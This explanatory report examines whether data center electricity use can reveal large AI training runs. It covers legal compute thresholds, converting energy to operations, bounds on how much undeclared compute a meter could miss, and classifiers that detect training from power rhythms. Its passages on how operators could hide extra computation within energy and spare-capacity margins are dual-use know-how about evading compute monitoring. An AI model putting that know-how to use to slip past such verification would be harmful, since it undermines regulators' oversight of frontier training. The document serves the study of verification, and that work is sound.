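# Data Center Power Draw as Evidence of Large AI Training Runs When Electricity Use Is Flexible

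## Why electricity use might reveal a large training run

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains an existing one further. Thousands of specialized chips work through a large dataset together, often for weeks or months, and adjust the model's internal numbers slightly at each step. Inference is the computation that a finished model uses to answer requests. Training and inference use the same kinds of chips and data centers.

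Researchers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform (one operation is roughly one multiplication or addition). A chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second. Similarly, power, in megawatts (MW), is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy, in megawatt-hours (MWh) or gigawatt-hours (GWh, a thousand MWh), is the total it uses over a period. A site that draws 1 MW for a day uses 24 MWh.

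A training run of 10^26 operations is a useful example because several laws set a threshold there. Under ordinary assumptions about chips and cooling, it uses about 97 GWh, or 45 MW for 90 days. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the run would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for the same 90 days, running at an average of 34% of their theoretical speed. That count is rough, since about 38,000 chips would be enough if an H100 peaks at 10^15 operations a second. Either way, the run needs a very large supply of electricity, which is usually metered.

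Some proposals for governing AI would have an outside party, the verifier, use power data to find large training runs or to check what operators declare about the work their data centers do. But operators are learning to cut, delay or relocate their electricity use when the grid is strained, and each of these responses alters the data a verifier would rely on.

### What governments want to know, and what the law counts

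A government that sets rules for the most capable models needs to know who is training them. Compute is a convenient way to identify these models because, as Heim and colleagues argued, new capabilities and their risks are likely to appear first in models trained with a great deal of it. States also have difficulty trusting one another. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes rivals who would all prefer to test their models more thoroughly but cannot check whether the others are being equally careful. Finland and Norway are leading an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have signed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The European Union backs the initiative, while the United States opposes international regulation.

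The European Union also has the lowest compute thresholds. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless its developer can show otherwise, and developers of such models have extra duties. The Commission may change this threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations or learning that it will. The FAQ also gives a looser, indicative threshold of 10^23 operations for deciding whether a model is "general-purpose" at all. It also requires developers to document the compute and energy they used, and the EU's AI Office can request those documents. The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models,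 block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists these powers as evaluating models before release, restricting access, and imposing fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The usual US threshold for a large training run is 10^26 operations. It first became prominent in Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report runs above that size. The federal government has since withdrawn the order, but two states have kept the threshold. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, combines it with a revenue threshold of $500 million, as Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* explains. New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to match California's law more closely, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The Act now uses the same two thresholds. California counts the compute used for fine-tuning and later modification as well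 as initial training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). This matters for metering because the operations counted toward one legal total may take place months apart.

These thresholds correspond to very different levels of electricity use. The figures below assume that every run is as efficient as the 97 GWh example and takes the same 90 days.

| Operations | Where the line applies | Energy | Average power over 90 days |
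|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU, indicative line for general-purpose models | 97 MWh | 45 kW |
| 10^25 | EU, presumption of high impact capabilities | 9.7 GWh | 4.5 MW |
| 10^26 | California and New York | 97 GWh | 45 MW |

An extra load of 45 kW would go unnoticed at any commercial data center, and a large site could draw an extra 4.5 MW without looking unusual. Electricity use is therefore much more useful for detecting training runs at the American threshold than at either European one.

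CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that both American state laws place obligations only on model developers. An earlier California bill would also have bound the companies supplying the compute, but it did not become law. So the developer, which has the most to lose by crossing a law's compute threshold, generally supplies the figure that determines whether the law applies. Critics of SB 53 already worry that firms will stop just short of its threshold. An independent measurement would give regulators a way to check the developer's figure.

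### From chip logs to electricity meters

The first detailed proposals for checking training runs were modeled on nuclear arms control and paid little attention to electricity. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how inspectors verify nuclear agreements and distinguishes between confirming that a declared facility does what its owner says and finding undeclared facilities. The inspection system was built mainly for the first task and repeatedly failed at the second. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments then strengthened the system considerably.

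Shavit proposed inspecting the chips themselves. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it is training. The developer would keep a transcript of the run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions, and inspectors would sample chips at random to check that the fingerprints match the transcripts. A registry of chip owners would prevent anyone from secretly stockpiling chips. A run of H operations that lasts T days, on chips that each perform a operations a day, needs at least H/(aT) chips, so for a given duration, larger runs use more chips and are easier to detect. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch a run of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability, assuming ten million chips worldwide. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

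That paper mentions power only in passing, as one reason why data center operators buy most of these chips, but two of its points also apply to metering. The formula H/(aT) also governs power, so a developer who uses fewer chips draws fewer megawatts but needs more days, and the total energy stays roughly the same. Shavit also conceded that there was no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing other heavy computation, such as climate modeling, and metering has the same problem.

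A year later Heim and colleagues proposed using records that cloud companies and other compute providers already keep to determine what kind of computation a customer is running ("workload classification") and how much ("compute accounting"). Providers record which chips a customer rents and for how long for billing, and they track power consumption and network traffic to keep their equipment working properly. Heim and colleagues argued that large-scale training should stand out in these records because it keeps tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant level of use, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the outside world.

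Earlier experiments sorted AI workloads by model architecture with 95% accuracy, and classifiers using only power draw did about as well on other kinds of high-performance computing. But the researchers generated most of the data by running the workloads themselves on a few hardware configurations, and Heim and colleagues doubted that the results would carry over to commercial data centers. They also thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high when a false alarm goes to a regulator.

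In this scheme, a provider cooperating with the authorities supplies power readings taken inside the building, for each chip or server. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes measuring energy use from outside, without the provider's cooperation. Energy monitoring is one of the paper's ten verification methods, and one of five that a country could use with little or no access to the country it suspects. The monitoring country could obtain grid data through espionage, or install devices that measure activity on the grid. A verifier would then convert the energy reaching a site into an approximate number of operations and judge whether the site was larger than an agreement allowed. As a precedent, the paper cites economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the growth was exaggerated.

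Although they listed the method, they wrote that coarse readings might catch only large violations, and that finding an unauthorized training run might need something more precise. In this early form, energy monitoring was mainly a way to assess buildings. Research has since moved toward identifying the work done inside them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for the signature of training in a whole facility's power draw, and *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines monitoring from the grid.

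### Four questions that power data might answer

A verifier with a power record might want to know any of these things:

- Is there a large computing site here at all?
- How much compute did the site perform?
- Was the work training, or something else?
- Which training run did the work belong to?

The existence of a site is the easiest thing to establish, though a power record can only show that something large is running. A factory might also draw a steady 45 MW, so the verifier needs some other reason to think the building holds chips, unless it is a declared data center.

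Estimating compute from electricity use requires converting energy to operations, and the result depends on the chips and how well the operator uses them. The estimate doesn't show what the compute was used for. Heim and colleagues give the example of one set of chips that could spend the same period on a single large training run, on several small ones, or on serving a finished model to customers, and the total compute might be the same in each case. That total is still an upper limit on the compute used by any single run at the site.

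To identify training, a verifier needs to know how the power draw changes over time. Assigning the work to a particular run is harder still, but the legal thresholds require it because they apply to the total operations used for each model, wherever and whenever they took place. Two 50 GWh jobs in one building might be halves of the same run or unrelated. A power record alone provides very little evidence of which is true, so the verifier would also need other records.

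### The argument for metering

Nobody has to accept the whole case for power monitoring in order to use part of it. Set out in full, it rests on five premises:

1. A large training run needs a great deal of electricity.
2. Energy limits compute, so the electricity a site has used caps the number of operations it can have performed.
3. Training has a recognizable pattern of power draw.
4. The meter measures what the chips draw.
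5. One site's record covers the whole run.

The claim that a training run needs a large amount of electricity is hard to dispute at 10^26 operations but weaker at 10^25. Electricity use is better evidence that a site did not complete a large run than that it did. A site that used 20 GWh over three months almost certainly did not complete the 97 GWh run, unless its chips were several times as efficient as the example assumes. But a site that used 200 GWh may have completed two such runs or none. The upper limit that electricity use places on compute is also approximate, because power does not rise in simple proportion to the work done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, a 2026 paper, is about the limits of this kind of inference.

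Large training runs can produce two recognizable patterns of electricity use. The first is a high draw that hardly changes for weeks. Climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modeling can produce the same pattern, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that power monitoring cannot distinguish them from training without other signals. The second is a rhythm. In synchronous training, all the chips compute, exchange results and compute again, so the whole building's draw rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson and colleagues call this the iteration cadence. In simulated data center power, their method detected at least 96% of training runs against a declared inference workload, with a 1% false alarm rate, when the operator did not try to hide them. This is good reason to take seriously the idea that electricity use can reveal training, though a simulation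 cannot settle how real facilities behave.

The early proposals included less discussion of where to measure electricity use. A provider's meters inside the building take readings close to the chips. Grid data shows how much electricity a site buys, and a site with its own batteries or generators may buy more or less than its chips are using at any given moment.

Flexible electricity use makes these premises less reliable, even when the operator isn't hiding anything. Research on verification and research on flexible demand have developed largely separately, so the following points are inferred from how each works. When an operator shifts work across hours, for example by slowing a run every evening while the grid is under strain, the long, level power draw that a verifier might expect from training disappears. When the operator shifts work across sites, each site's meter records only part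 of the run's energy. With on-site storage, the electricity passing through the utility meter at a given moment can differ from the electricity the chips are using.

### Seconds, hours and months

How much any of this matters depends on the time scale of the evidence.

The rhythm of training iterations is visible only at the scale of seconds. A meter needs at least two readings per cycle to capture it, so Kimpson and colleagues assume a meter that samples twice a second or faster. Utilities commonly record averages over 15 minutes to an hour. At one iteration a second, a 15-minute average combines about 900 iterations into one number, which erases the rhythm.

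At the scale of hours, those same utility readings show whether a site's load is level, when it drops and how quickly it recovers. Most requests to cut demand also last for hours. If the operator of the example run shut it down completely for four hours, the interruption would be obvious in the hourly data, but the run's total energy use would fall by only 180 MWh, or about 0.2%. If the operator made up the work later, the total would not fall at all.

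Over weeks or months, only the run's total electricity use remains visible. An ordinary bill would show the roughly 32 GWh that the example run adds every 30 days, but not what the electricity was used for. A battery that evened out the draw from one second to the next could erase the cadence from the utility meter's readings and leave the total almost unchanged. Moving the run to another site halfway through would halve the electricity it used at the first site, but a fast enough meter there could still detect the cadence during the 45 days before the move.

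## Estimating compute from energy use

To convert an electricity total into a number of operations, a verifier needs to know how much energy each operation uses. Each chip in the example run is assumed, in round numbers, to perform 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed, and to draw 1.4 kW, including cooling and its share of the server's power. Dividing 1,400 joules a second by 4×10^14 operations a second gives 3.5×10^-12 joules, or 3.5 picojoules (pJ), per operation.

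At that speed, 10^26 operations take 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At 1.4 kW per chip, the run uses about 97 GWh. Finishing it in 90 days requires about 32,000 chips, which together draw 45 MW.

The 1.4 kW figure is probably a little high. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The server drew a median of 7.9 kW, just under 1 kW per chip, while training a 13-billion-parameter language model. It drew no more than 8.5 kW in a stress test, although its manufacturer rates it at 10.2 kW. The 1.4 kW figure therefore leaves about 0.4 kW per chip for cooling, network equipment and losses in power conversion. At 1.2 kW per chip, the run would use 83 GWh.

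The choice of chip matters more. Suppose a newer chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second and draws 1.75 kW with cooling. Each operation uses half as much energy, and the same run needs about 13,000 chips, 22.5 MW and 49 GWh. A verifier who saw 97 GWh on the meter and assumed the older chip would estimate 10^26 operations, but the operator could have performed twice that many with the newer chip.

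The energy needed for a given amount of compute also depends on how well the operator uses the chips. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice on the same server, changing only the batch size, the number of images processed at each step. Both runs went through the same images 200 times, so they needed about the same arithmetic. With small batches, the chips were 36% busy, and training took more than 26 hours and 123 kWh. With large batches, they were 77% busy, and training took about 5 hours and 30 kWh. The large-batch run drew more power, 6.3 kW against 4.7 kW, so higher power draw did not mean a larger run.

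### Why one energy total fits many amounts of work

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, puts these effects into a single model. The paper is about how much computation ran, leaving aside whether its rhythm identifies it as training. At any moment, a chip's power draw is

P = rF + P0

where F is the number of operations per second and r is the energy each one costs. P0 is overhead: the power that goes to leakage in the circuits, cooling and idle components however much the chip computes. Adding this up over a day or a month gives total energy as the average cost per operation times the number of operations, plus the overhead energy. The verifier sees only the total. A small amount of expensive work and a large amount of cheap work can produce exactly the same reading.

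The cost r varies because a circuit uses energy when it switches between 0 and 1. The energy per operation depends on how much circuitry the operation involves, what fraction of it switches, and the square of the supply voltage. In practice, four things change it:

- **Number format.** Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Shorter numbers need less circuitry, so each operation is cheaper.
- **Data values.** Multiplying zeros switches very little, while multiplying numbers whose bits keep changing switches a great deal.
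- **Memory access.** Fetching numbers from memory outside the chip's own caches costs extra energy.
- **Voltage.** Chips generally run at a lower voltage when their clock is slower, and this makes each operation cheaper.

The researchers measured the first three on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. They had it multiply square matrices because this takes a known number of operations (2n³ for n×n matrices). They tried 60 combinations of format, data and memory use. Number format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, data values by 1.88 and memory access by only 1.04. Memory access would probably matter more for work that does less arithmetic on each number it fetches. They could not control the clock on the computing platform, so they estimated a factor of about 1.5 for voltage from the usual range of supply voltages.

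Of the combinations tested, multiplying 8-bit zeros used the least energy, at 0.79 pJ per operation, and multiplying 32-bit numbers chosen to switch as many bits as possible used the most, at 19.5 pJ. If the example's 97 GWh all went to A100s working at one of these extremes, they could perform as few as 1.8×10^25 operations or as many as 4.5×10^26. That range is artificially wide because no real training run consists only of multiplying zeros. But even within 16-bit arithmetic, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ, so a verifier who knew the number format would still be uncertain by a factor of two.

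Electricity use reflects every operation the chips execute, while a developer may report only the operations its algorithm requires. If the chips repeat some calculations to save memory, for example, the two counts will differ even when the developer is honest.

### How much undeclared work a meter could miss

A verifier usually has both the meter readings and the operator's declaration of what it ran. It still needs to know whether the site could have done a substantial amount of other work without using more electricity than the declared work could explain. Kimpson, Baker and Graham derive a limit on that undeclared work, assuming that the meter is accurate and that the declared work took place. The verifier has to check separately that the declared work took place.

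The unit of work is one machine, meaning all the operations a chip could perform during the period at its published peak speed in the declared number format. Declared utilization, h, is the share of that capacity the declared work uses. β is the amount of undeclared work the verifier cannot rule out, in the same unit.

Energy sets one limit on β. The verifier doesn't know exactly what the declared work cost, only that each operation used between r_lo and r_hi, so it has to accept any total up to the higher figure. If the work actually cost r_lo, the difference is energy that could have paid for something else. Uncertainty about the overhead, ΔE0, adds to this margin. Dividing the margin by r_cov, the least that an undeclared operation could cost, gives the number of extra operations it could have paid for. As a fraction of the machine's capacity, C_max, this comes to sh + b, where

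s = (r_hi − r_lo) / r_cov and b = ΔE0 / (r_cov × C_max).

Time sets the other limit. The declared work occupies at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h for anything else. If the undeclared work uses a number format that runs γ times as fast, at most (1 − h)γ fits into the remaining time. Undeclared work has to stay within both limits, so

β(h) = min[sh + b, (1 − h)γ].

As a chip's declared work increases, the energy margin that could hide extra electricity use starts small and grows, while the time left for extra work shrinks to zero. The worst case for the verifier is therefore a chip partly occupied with declared work.

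For declared work in 16-bit numbers and undeclared work in 8-bit numbers, the A100 measurements give s ≈ 2.14 and b ≈ 0.26, and the published peak speeds give γ = 2. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where both equal 1.16. A verifier who has a power meter and has confirmed the number format therefore cannot rule out 1.16 machines' worth of undeclared operations. This figure can exceed one because the unit is defined by 16-bit operations, and 8-bit operations run twice as fast.

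The 1.16 figure is deliberately pessimistic. It combines the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive undeclared work, and perhaps no real workload could achieve all three at once. To test how much undeclared work could be hidden in practice, the researchers compared pairs of ten-second runs that did the same declared work and used almost the same energy, with one run in each pair also doing undeclared work. The largest amount that still passed the energy test was 0.41 machines, at h = 0.216, where the formula allows 0.72. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Using the speeds the researchers achieved instead of the published peaks would lower the upper figure to 0.91.

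### How more information narrows the bound

Each row of this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it and adds another.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst-case β | What the figure depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The energy total and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | The declared work really ran, in the declared format |
| What the declared work costs, from running it again | 0.34 | The verifier knows the chip's clock and memory use, and its own hardware matches to within 0.05 pJ per operation |
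| Undeclared work resembles one of two language-model workloads | 0.071 | Each undeclared operation costs at least 2.53 pJ, up from 0.51 pJ |
| The chip was warm and in use throughout | 0.059 | The uncertainty in overhead falls from 41 W to 31 W |

Running the declared work again helps because the verifier can measure its energy use instead of allowing for the whole range. The 0.05 pJ allowance is an assumption based on measurements on three more A100s, which agreed to within 2–3%. Measurements on different hardware might agree less well. With an allowance of 0.2 pJ, the bound would be about 0.54.

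The larger difficulty is that the verifier may not know what clock speed and voltage the operator used. In that case, rerunning the work barely helps, and the bound stays at about 1. The operator could fix the clock speed by policy, the chip could report it in a form the verifier can trust, or a sensor beside the rack might detect it. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham write that none of these methods can be deployed yet. Every row below the first therefore depends on a capability that verifiers do not yet have.

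The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from assuming that the undeclared work is useful. The original bound allows for operations that use as little energy as multiplying zeros, which would be useless for training a model. The researchers measured the energy used by part of a real language model, Pythia-6.9B, as it processed ordinary text in 8-bit numbers. In two configurations, its operations used about five or six times as much energy as the least energy-intensive ones, so the same spare energy would support far fewer of them. This is a reasonable guide to how much energy useful work might need, but other useful work could need less, and the researchers don't claim that 2.53 pJ is a general minimum.

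The last reduction is small. A chip that is busy throughout the period cannot have overhead as low as that of a cold, unused chip, so the verifier can allow for a narrower range. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining 0.059, and the researchers estimate that measuring it directly would lower the bound to 0.030.

For large training runs, a better assumption may be that the undeclared work also uses 16-bit numbers. It would then run no faster than the declared work and use more energy per operation than 8-bit arithmetic. The bound falls from 1.16 to 0.66, or to 0.23 if the verifier can also rerun the declared work under the conditions above. The researchers consider the assumption realistic because training a frontier model in 8-bit integers isn't viable. It may be weaker on newer chips, which support an 8-bit floating-point format that developers can use for training.

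All these figures describe single A100s. A data center has thousands of chips sharing power and cooling equipment, and its operator decides how to divide the declared work among them. The researchers did not derive a version of the formula for a whole facility. They also used the energy counter built into the chip, whereas a verifier's meter on the power feed would include conversion losses and cooling, which would make the overhead more uncertain. The A100's clock also stayed within about 3% of a single speed while they measured the energy use of declared work. An operator free to change the clock might have a wider range of energy use to exploit, so even 1.16 may be too low in that case.

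The example's 32,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, could perform roughly 2.5×10^26 operations in 90 days. Nobody has shown that the A100 fractions apply to the whole cluster, but if they did, the experiment's 0.41 machines would correspond to about 10^26 operations, as many as the example run. Even 0.059 machines would correspond to 1.5×10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

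### Spare capacity and slower clocks at flexible sites

Kimpson, Baker and Graham did not study sites that adjust their electricity use for the grid, so the points below about what would change at such sites are inferences from their formula.

Moving work between hours does little by itself to change the bound, which uses total energy over the whole period. But if a pause comes at the end of one month and the catch-up at the start of the next, a verifier working from monthly totals would have to add the two months together.

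Spare capacity matters more. An operator that expects to pause its site for four hours a day needs about 20% more chips to finish the same work. The chips then have free time for other work. With the A100 values, reducing declared utilization h from 0.9 to 0.7 triples the amount of undeclared work the verifier can't rule out, from 0.2 machines to 0.6, because free time is the tighter limit in both cases. An operator can have good reasons to keep this capacity free, so the verifier can't treat it as a sign of cheating.

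These two values are also more favorable than a verifier should expect from real training. The formula measures utilization against published peak speed, and the example's chips reach only 40% of that speed when working all day. Their declared utilization is therefore about 0.4, which gives a bound of 1.1. To use the lower values, the verifier would have to measure utilization against the speed the chips can sustain, and have reason to believe that undeclared work couldn't run faster.

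Interval data could reduce some of the uncertainty that spare capacity creates. If the site's power falls to its idle level during a four-hour pause, the chips did very little in those hours, and the verifier can subtract those hours from the free time. To do this, the verifier would need to know the site's idle power. The H100 server that Latif and colleagues measured drew 1.86 kW when idle, almost a quarter of what it drew in training. At that rate, the example's 32,000 chips would draw 7.5 MW when idle, excluding cooling. The reading also has to come from a point where a battery or generator can't mask the chips' draw.

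Some operators will slow their chips during a grid emergency instead of stopping them. Lowering the clock speed alone does not change the switching energy per operation, because the chip just performs fewer operations each second. But chips usually lower the voltage along with the clock, and switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage. Going from 10% above the normal voltage to 10% below it would cut the switching energy of each operation by about a third. But a slower chip also takes longer to finish, so it spends more energy on overhead. The total energy for the same work could therefore go up or down.

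This effect on the energy total is probably modest. If a site slows its chips for four hours a day, even using a third less energy per operation in those hours would reduce the total by less than 6%. The effect matters more for checking declared work, because rerunning that work is informative only at a known clock speed and voltage. A flexible site may use several settings in one day, so the verifier would need a trustworthy record of when each one applied. Without that record, the verifier's bound would again be close to 1.

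### Why an energy threshold ages

A government could set a threshold in electricity, such as by requiring an audit of any site that uses 97 GWh in 90 days. Electricity use would be easy to measure, but the threshold's meaning would change over time. More efficient chips perform more operations with the same energy. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, which is how Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* defines software progress. An energy threshold therefore becomes outdated as either chips or algorithms improve, while only better algorithms make a threshold in operations outdated.

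In March 2025, Anthropic said that its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model was below the threshold of 10^26 operations but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). By December 2026 its models were far more capable, but most of those it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many had used considerably fewer.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses which measurements AI companies could use to limit the pace of development. According to a Chinese-language account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan argues that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, so total training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. He adds that a developer might stay at the frontier without any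 single run exceeding 10^26 operations, even if it placed no limit on the speed of its own research.

Some people conclude that monitoring compute is no longer a sound basis for controlling AI. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum discussion, backslashN (2026) calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. Nesov guesses that techniques new in 2026 have cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third. If one of Anthropic's strongest models originally took 3×10^26 operations, matching it would still take about 10^26, and surpassing it would take more. If these guesses are right, monitoring could still catch attempts to build the strongest models, at least for now.

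But the margin could disappear quickly. Suppose a model takes 10^26 operations today, chips become twice as efficient, and algorithms improve by Nesov's factor of three. An equally capable model would then need about 16 GWh, or 7.5 MW for 90 days, which is roughly what the example's 32,000 chips would use if they sat idle for the same period.

Nesov's estimates also show that operations and electricity use don't always change in proportion. Nesov had guessed that some earlier Claude models took 3×10^26 operations in an 8-bit format, which would require about 50,000 H100s. After Anthropic's announcement, Nesov considered a quarter of that number of operations but only halved the estimated number of chips, partly because the training may have used 16-bit numbers, which chips process more slowly. If the chips ran for the same time and at similar power per chip in both cases, the energy estimate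 would also fall only by half. Two runs can therefore rank differently by electricity use than under a legal threshold that counts every operation equally.

Lowering an aging compute threshold is the obvious remedy, but it makes metering harder. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 on its own may miss capable models, and the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. A 10^25 FLOP run draws only 4.5 MW at the example's efficiency, and about 2.3 MW on chips twice as efficient.

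Regulators could avoid part of the problem by keeping the legal threshold in operations and recalculating its energy equivalent for each generation of chips. That would account for better hardware, but not for better algorithms. Electricity use may stay useful for longer as a measure of a developer's overall resources. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which models learn from feedback on their own attempts. A site's energy total includes the electricity used for all of this work, even when no single model reaches the threshold.

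## Telling training from other work by its power pattern

To tell whether a site's computation was training, a verifier has to examine how the site's power draw rises and falls, not just its total energy use.

### Why training has a rhythm

The iteration cadence, the roughly once-a-second rise and fall in a training site's power draw, comes from how synchronous training divides the work. In each iteration, every chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model's numbers should change. The chips then wait for the slowest one and exchange their results, so they all begin the next iteration with the same updated model. A chip draws close to its maximum power while it calculates and much less while it waits for the exchange to finish.

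Most data centers lack this shared rhythm because they run many independent tasks, whose rises and falls in power draw tend to average out, as Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*. In a training cluster, the rises and falls coincide. Large clusters can shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing these swings. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, describe a milder case in which the load alternates between 50% and 100% of its rated level once a second.

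The speed of the cycle depends on the size of the model, the amount of data in each iteration, the chips and the network between them. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modeled it at 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second, or hertz (Hz). *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives iteration times of one to ten seconds, or 0.1 to 1 Hz. Together these estimates span 0.1 to 1.5 Hz, so "about once a second" is only a rough figure.

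In Ko and Zhu's model, the chips compute for 55–80% of each iteration and draw about 30% less power while they exchange results. In the example run, which draws 45 MW on average, power would swing by roughly 11 to 15 MW, depending on how much of the site's draw is cooling and other steady load.

Engineers at Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia, have measured swings of about that size. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about a year of grid measurements from a data center rated at 100 MW. In July 2025, operators noticed that the power on a nearby line was swinging by 10–15 MW, 0.4 times a second. The data center had been producing the same pattern before a recent line outage, but the outage concentrated the swings on one line, which made them look like a stability problem. The site's rhythm changed several times over the year,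 from 0.7 swings a second in the summer of 2024 to most often 0.2 after that, and each pattern lasted for at least several days. The data shows that a rhythm in this range can be visible from the grid. It does not show that training caused the rhythm, because Mishra and colleagues did not establish what the site was computing.

Power draw also fluctuates during inference, but the fluctuations are rarely synchronized. A server usually generates answers for many users at once, a small piece of text at a time, adding new requests and dropping finished ones at every step. The amount of work per step keeps changing, so no single frequency stands out. Processing a new prompt also causes a short burst of extra power draw, and these bursts occur whenever users send prompts. Because separate servers run independently, the combined fluctuation of 100 servers is only about ten times that of one server,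 compared with 100 times if they were synchronized.

Kimpson and colleagues note that some inference may produce a regular power cycle much like that of training, because the servers repeat the same steps in unison. Their examples are a developer running a model through a large batch of test questions and a group of servers that only reads prompts.

### Type of work and amount of work

Recognizing the rhythm of the power draw identifies the type of work but not how much of it was done. The rhythm depends on how long each training iteration takes, and an iteration may take as long on 3,000 chips as on 30,000. Most of the detectors described below also ignore the absolute size of the signal, so they don't estimate compute.

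In one simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, a training run used half of the metered electricity and unrelated work used the other half, and their classifiers flagged the run every time. A verifier who attributed all of the site's electricity to that run would overestimate its energy use by a factor of two. It would be safer to use the power pattern to identify when training was under way, and the electricity used during that time to set a loose upper limit on the size of the run. Detecting the pattern alone gives a regulator a reason to investigate but can't show that a run crossed a legal threshold.

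### Tests on single chips

The best measurements so far come from individual chips. Nvidia's chips continuously report their own power draw, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data center chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the other 185 were either idle chips or work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They then fitted a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. With 30 seconds of readings, it distinguished training from everything else 98.2% of the time. It missed about 1% of the training and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other runs as training.

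Even a 3% error rate would be a problem for continuous monitoring. A day contains 2,880 half-minute windows, so a chip that never trained a model would set off about 88 false alarms a day if errors were spread evenly. Errors are probably concentrated in workloads that are harder to classify, and a verifier would combine many windows before acting. Still, a classifier's accuracy on one window is a poor guide to how often inspectors would have to visit.

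The classifier carried over well to new hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, it classified undisguised work correctly more than 99% of the time. It did much worse when they fitted it to only one chip model, especially if that was a consumer chip and the test was on a data center chip. A regulator would therefore need recordings from a variety of chips, but not from every model it might encounter.

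All of these readings come from the operator's own equipment, and an operator who controls the software could falsify them. The method therefore requires protected counters, signed readings and monitoring software that the operator can't replace. Rahman and Tajdari assume these protections and leave the hardware for others to build.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the problem by measuring from outside the chip. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, another Nvidia data center chip, and took ten million readings a second. Their 930 five-second recordings cover 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including an idle chip. They recorded each model during inference and during three forms of training. Their classifier first separated AI work from other activity,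 then training from inference. It was 97% accurate on models that were not in its training data.

The experiment used only one chip, so there was no exchange of results between chips to detect. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, the step in each iteration that changes the model's weights. Power dips briefly during this step, probably because the speed of moving data to and from memory limits how much arithmetic the chip can do. Inference has no such step. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, which made training easier to identify. Iterations in a larger run can last up to ten seconds, so a five-second recording could miss the update entirely.

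The results barely changed when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256. But that still left about 39,000 readings a second, thousands of times more than Kimpson and colleagues consider realistic for a whole-building meter. The cadence is also much weaker on a single chip. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100, each iteration changed the chip's draw by only a few watts out of about 370. The large swings at a training site come from thousands of chips pausing together, so tests on one chip can't show how well detection would work for a building.

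### Checking the work against a declaration

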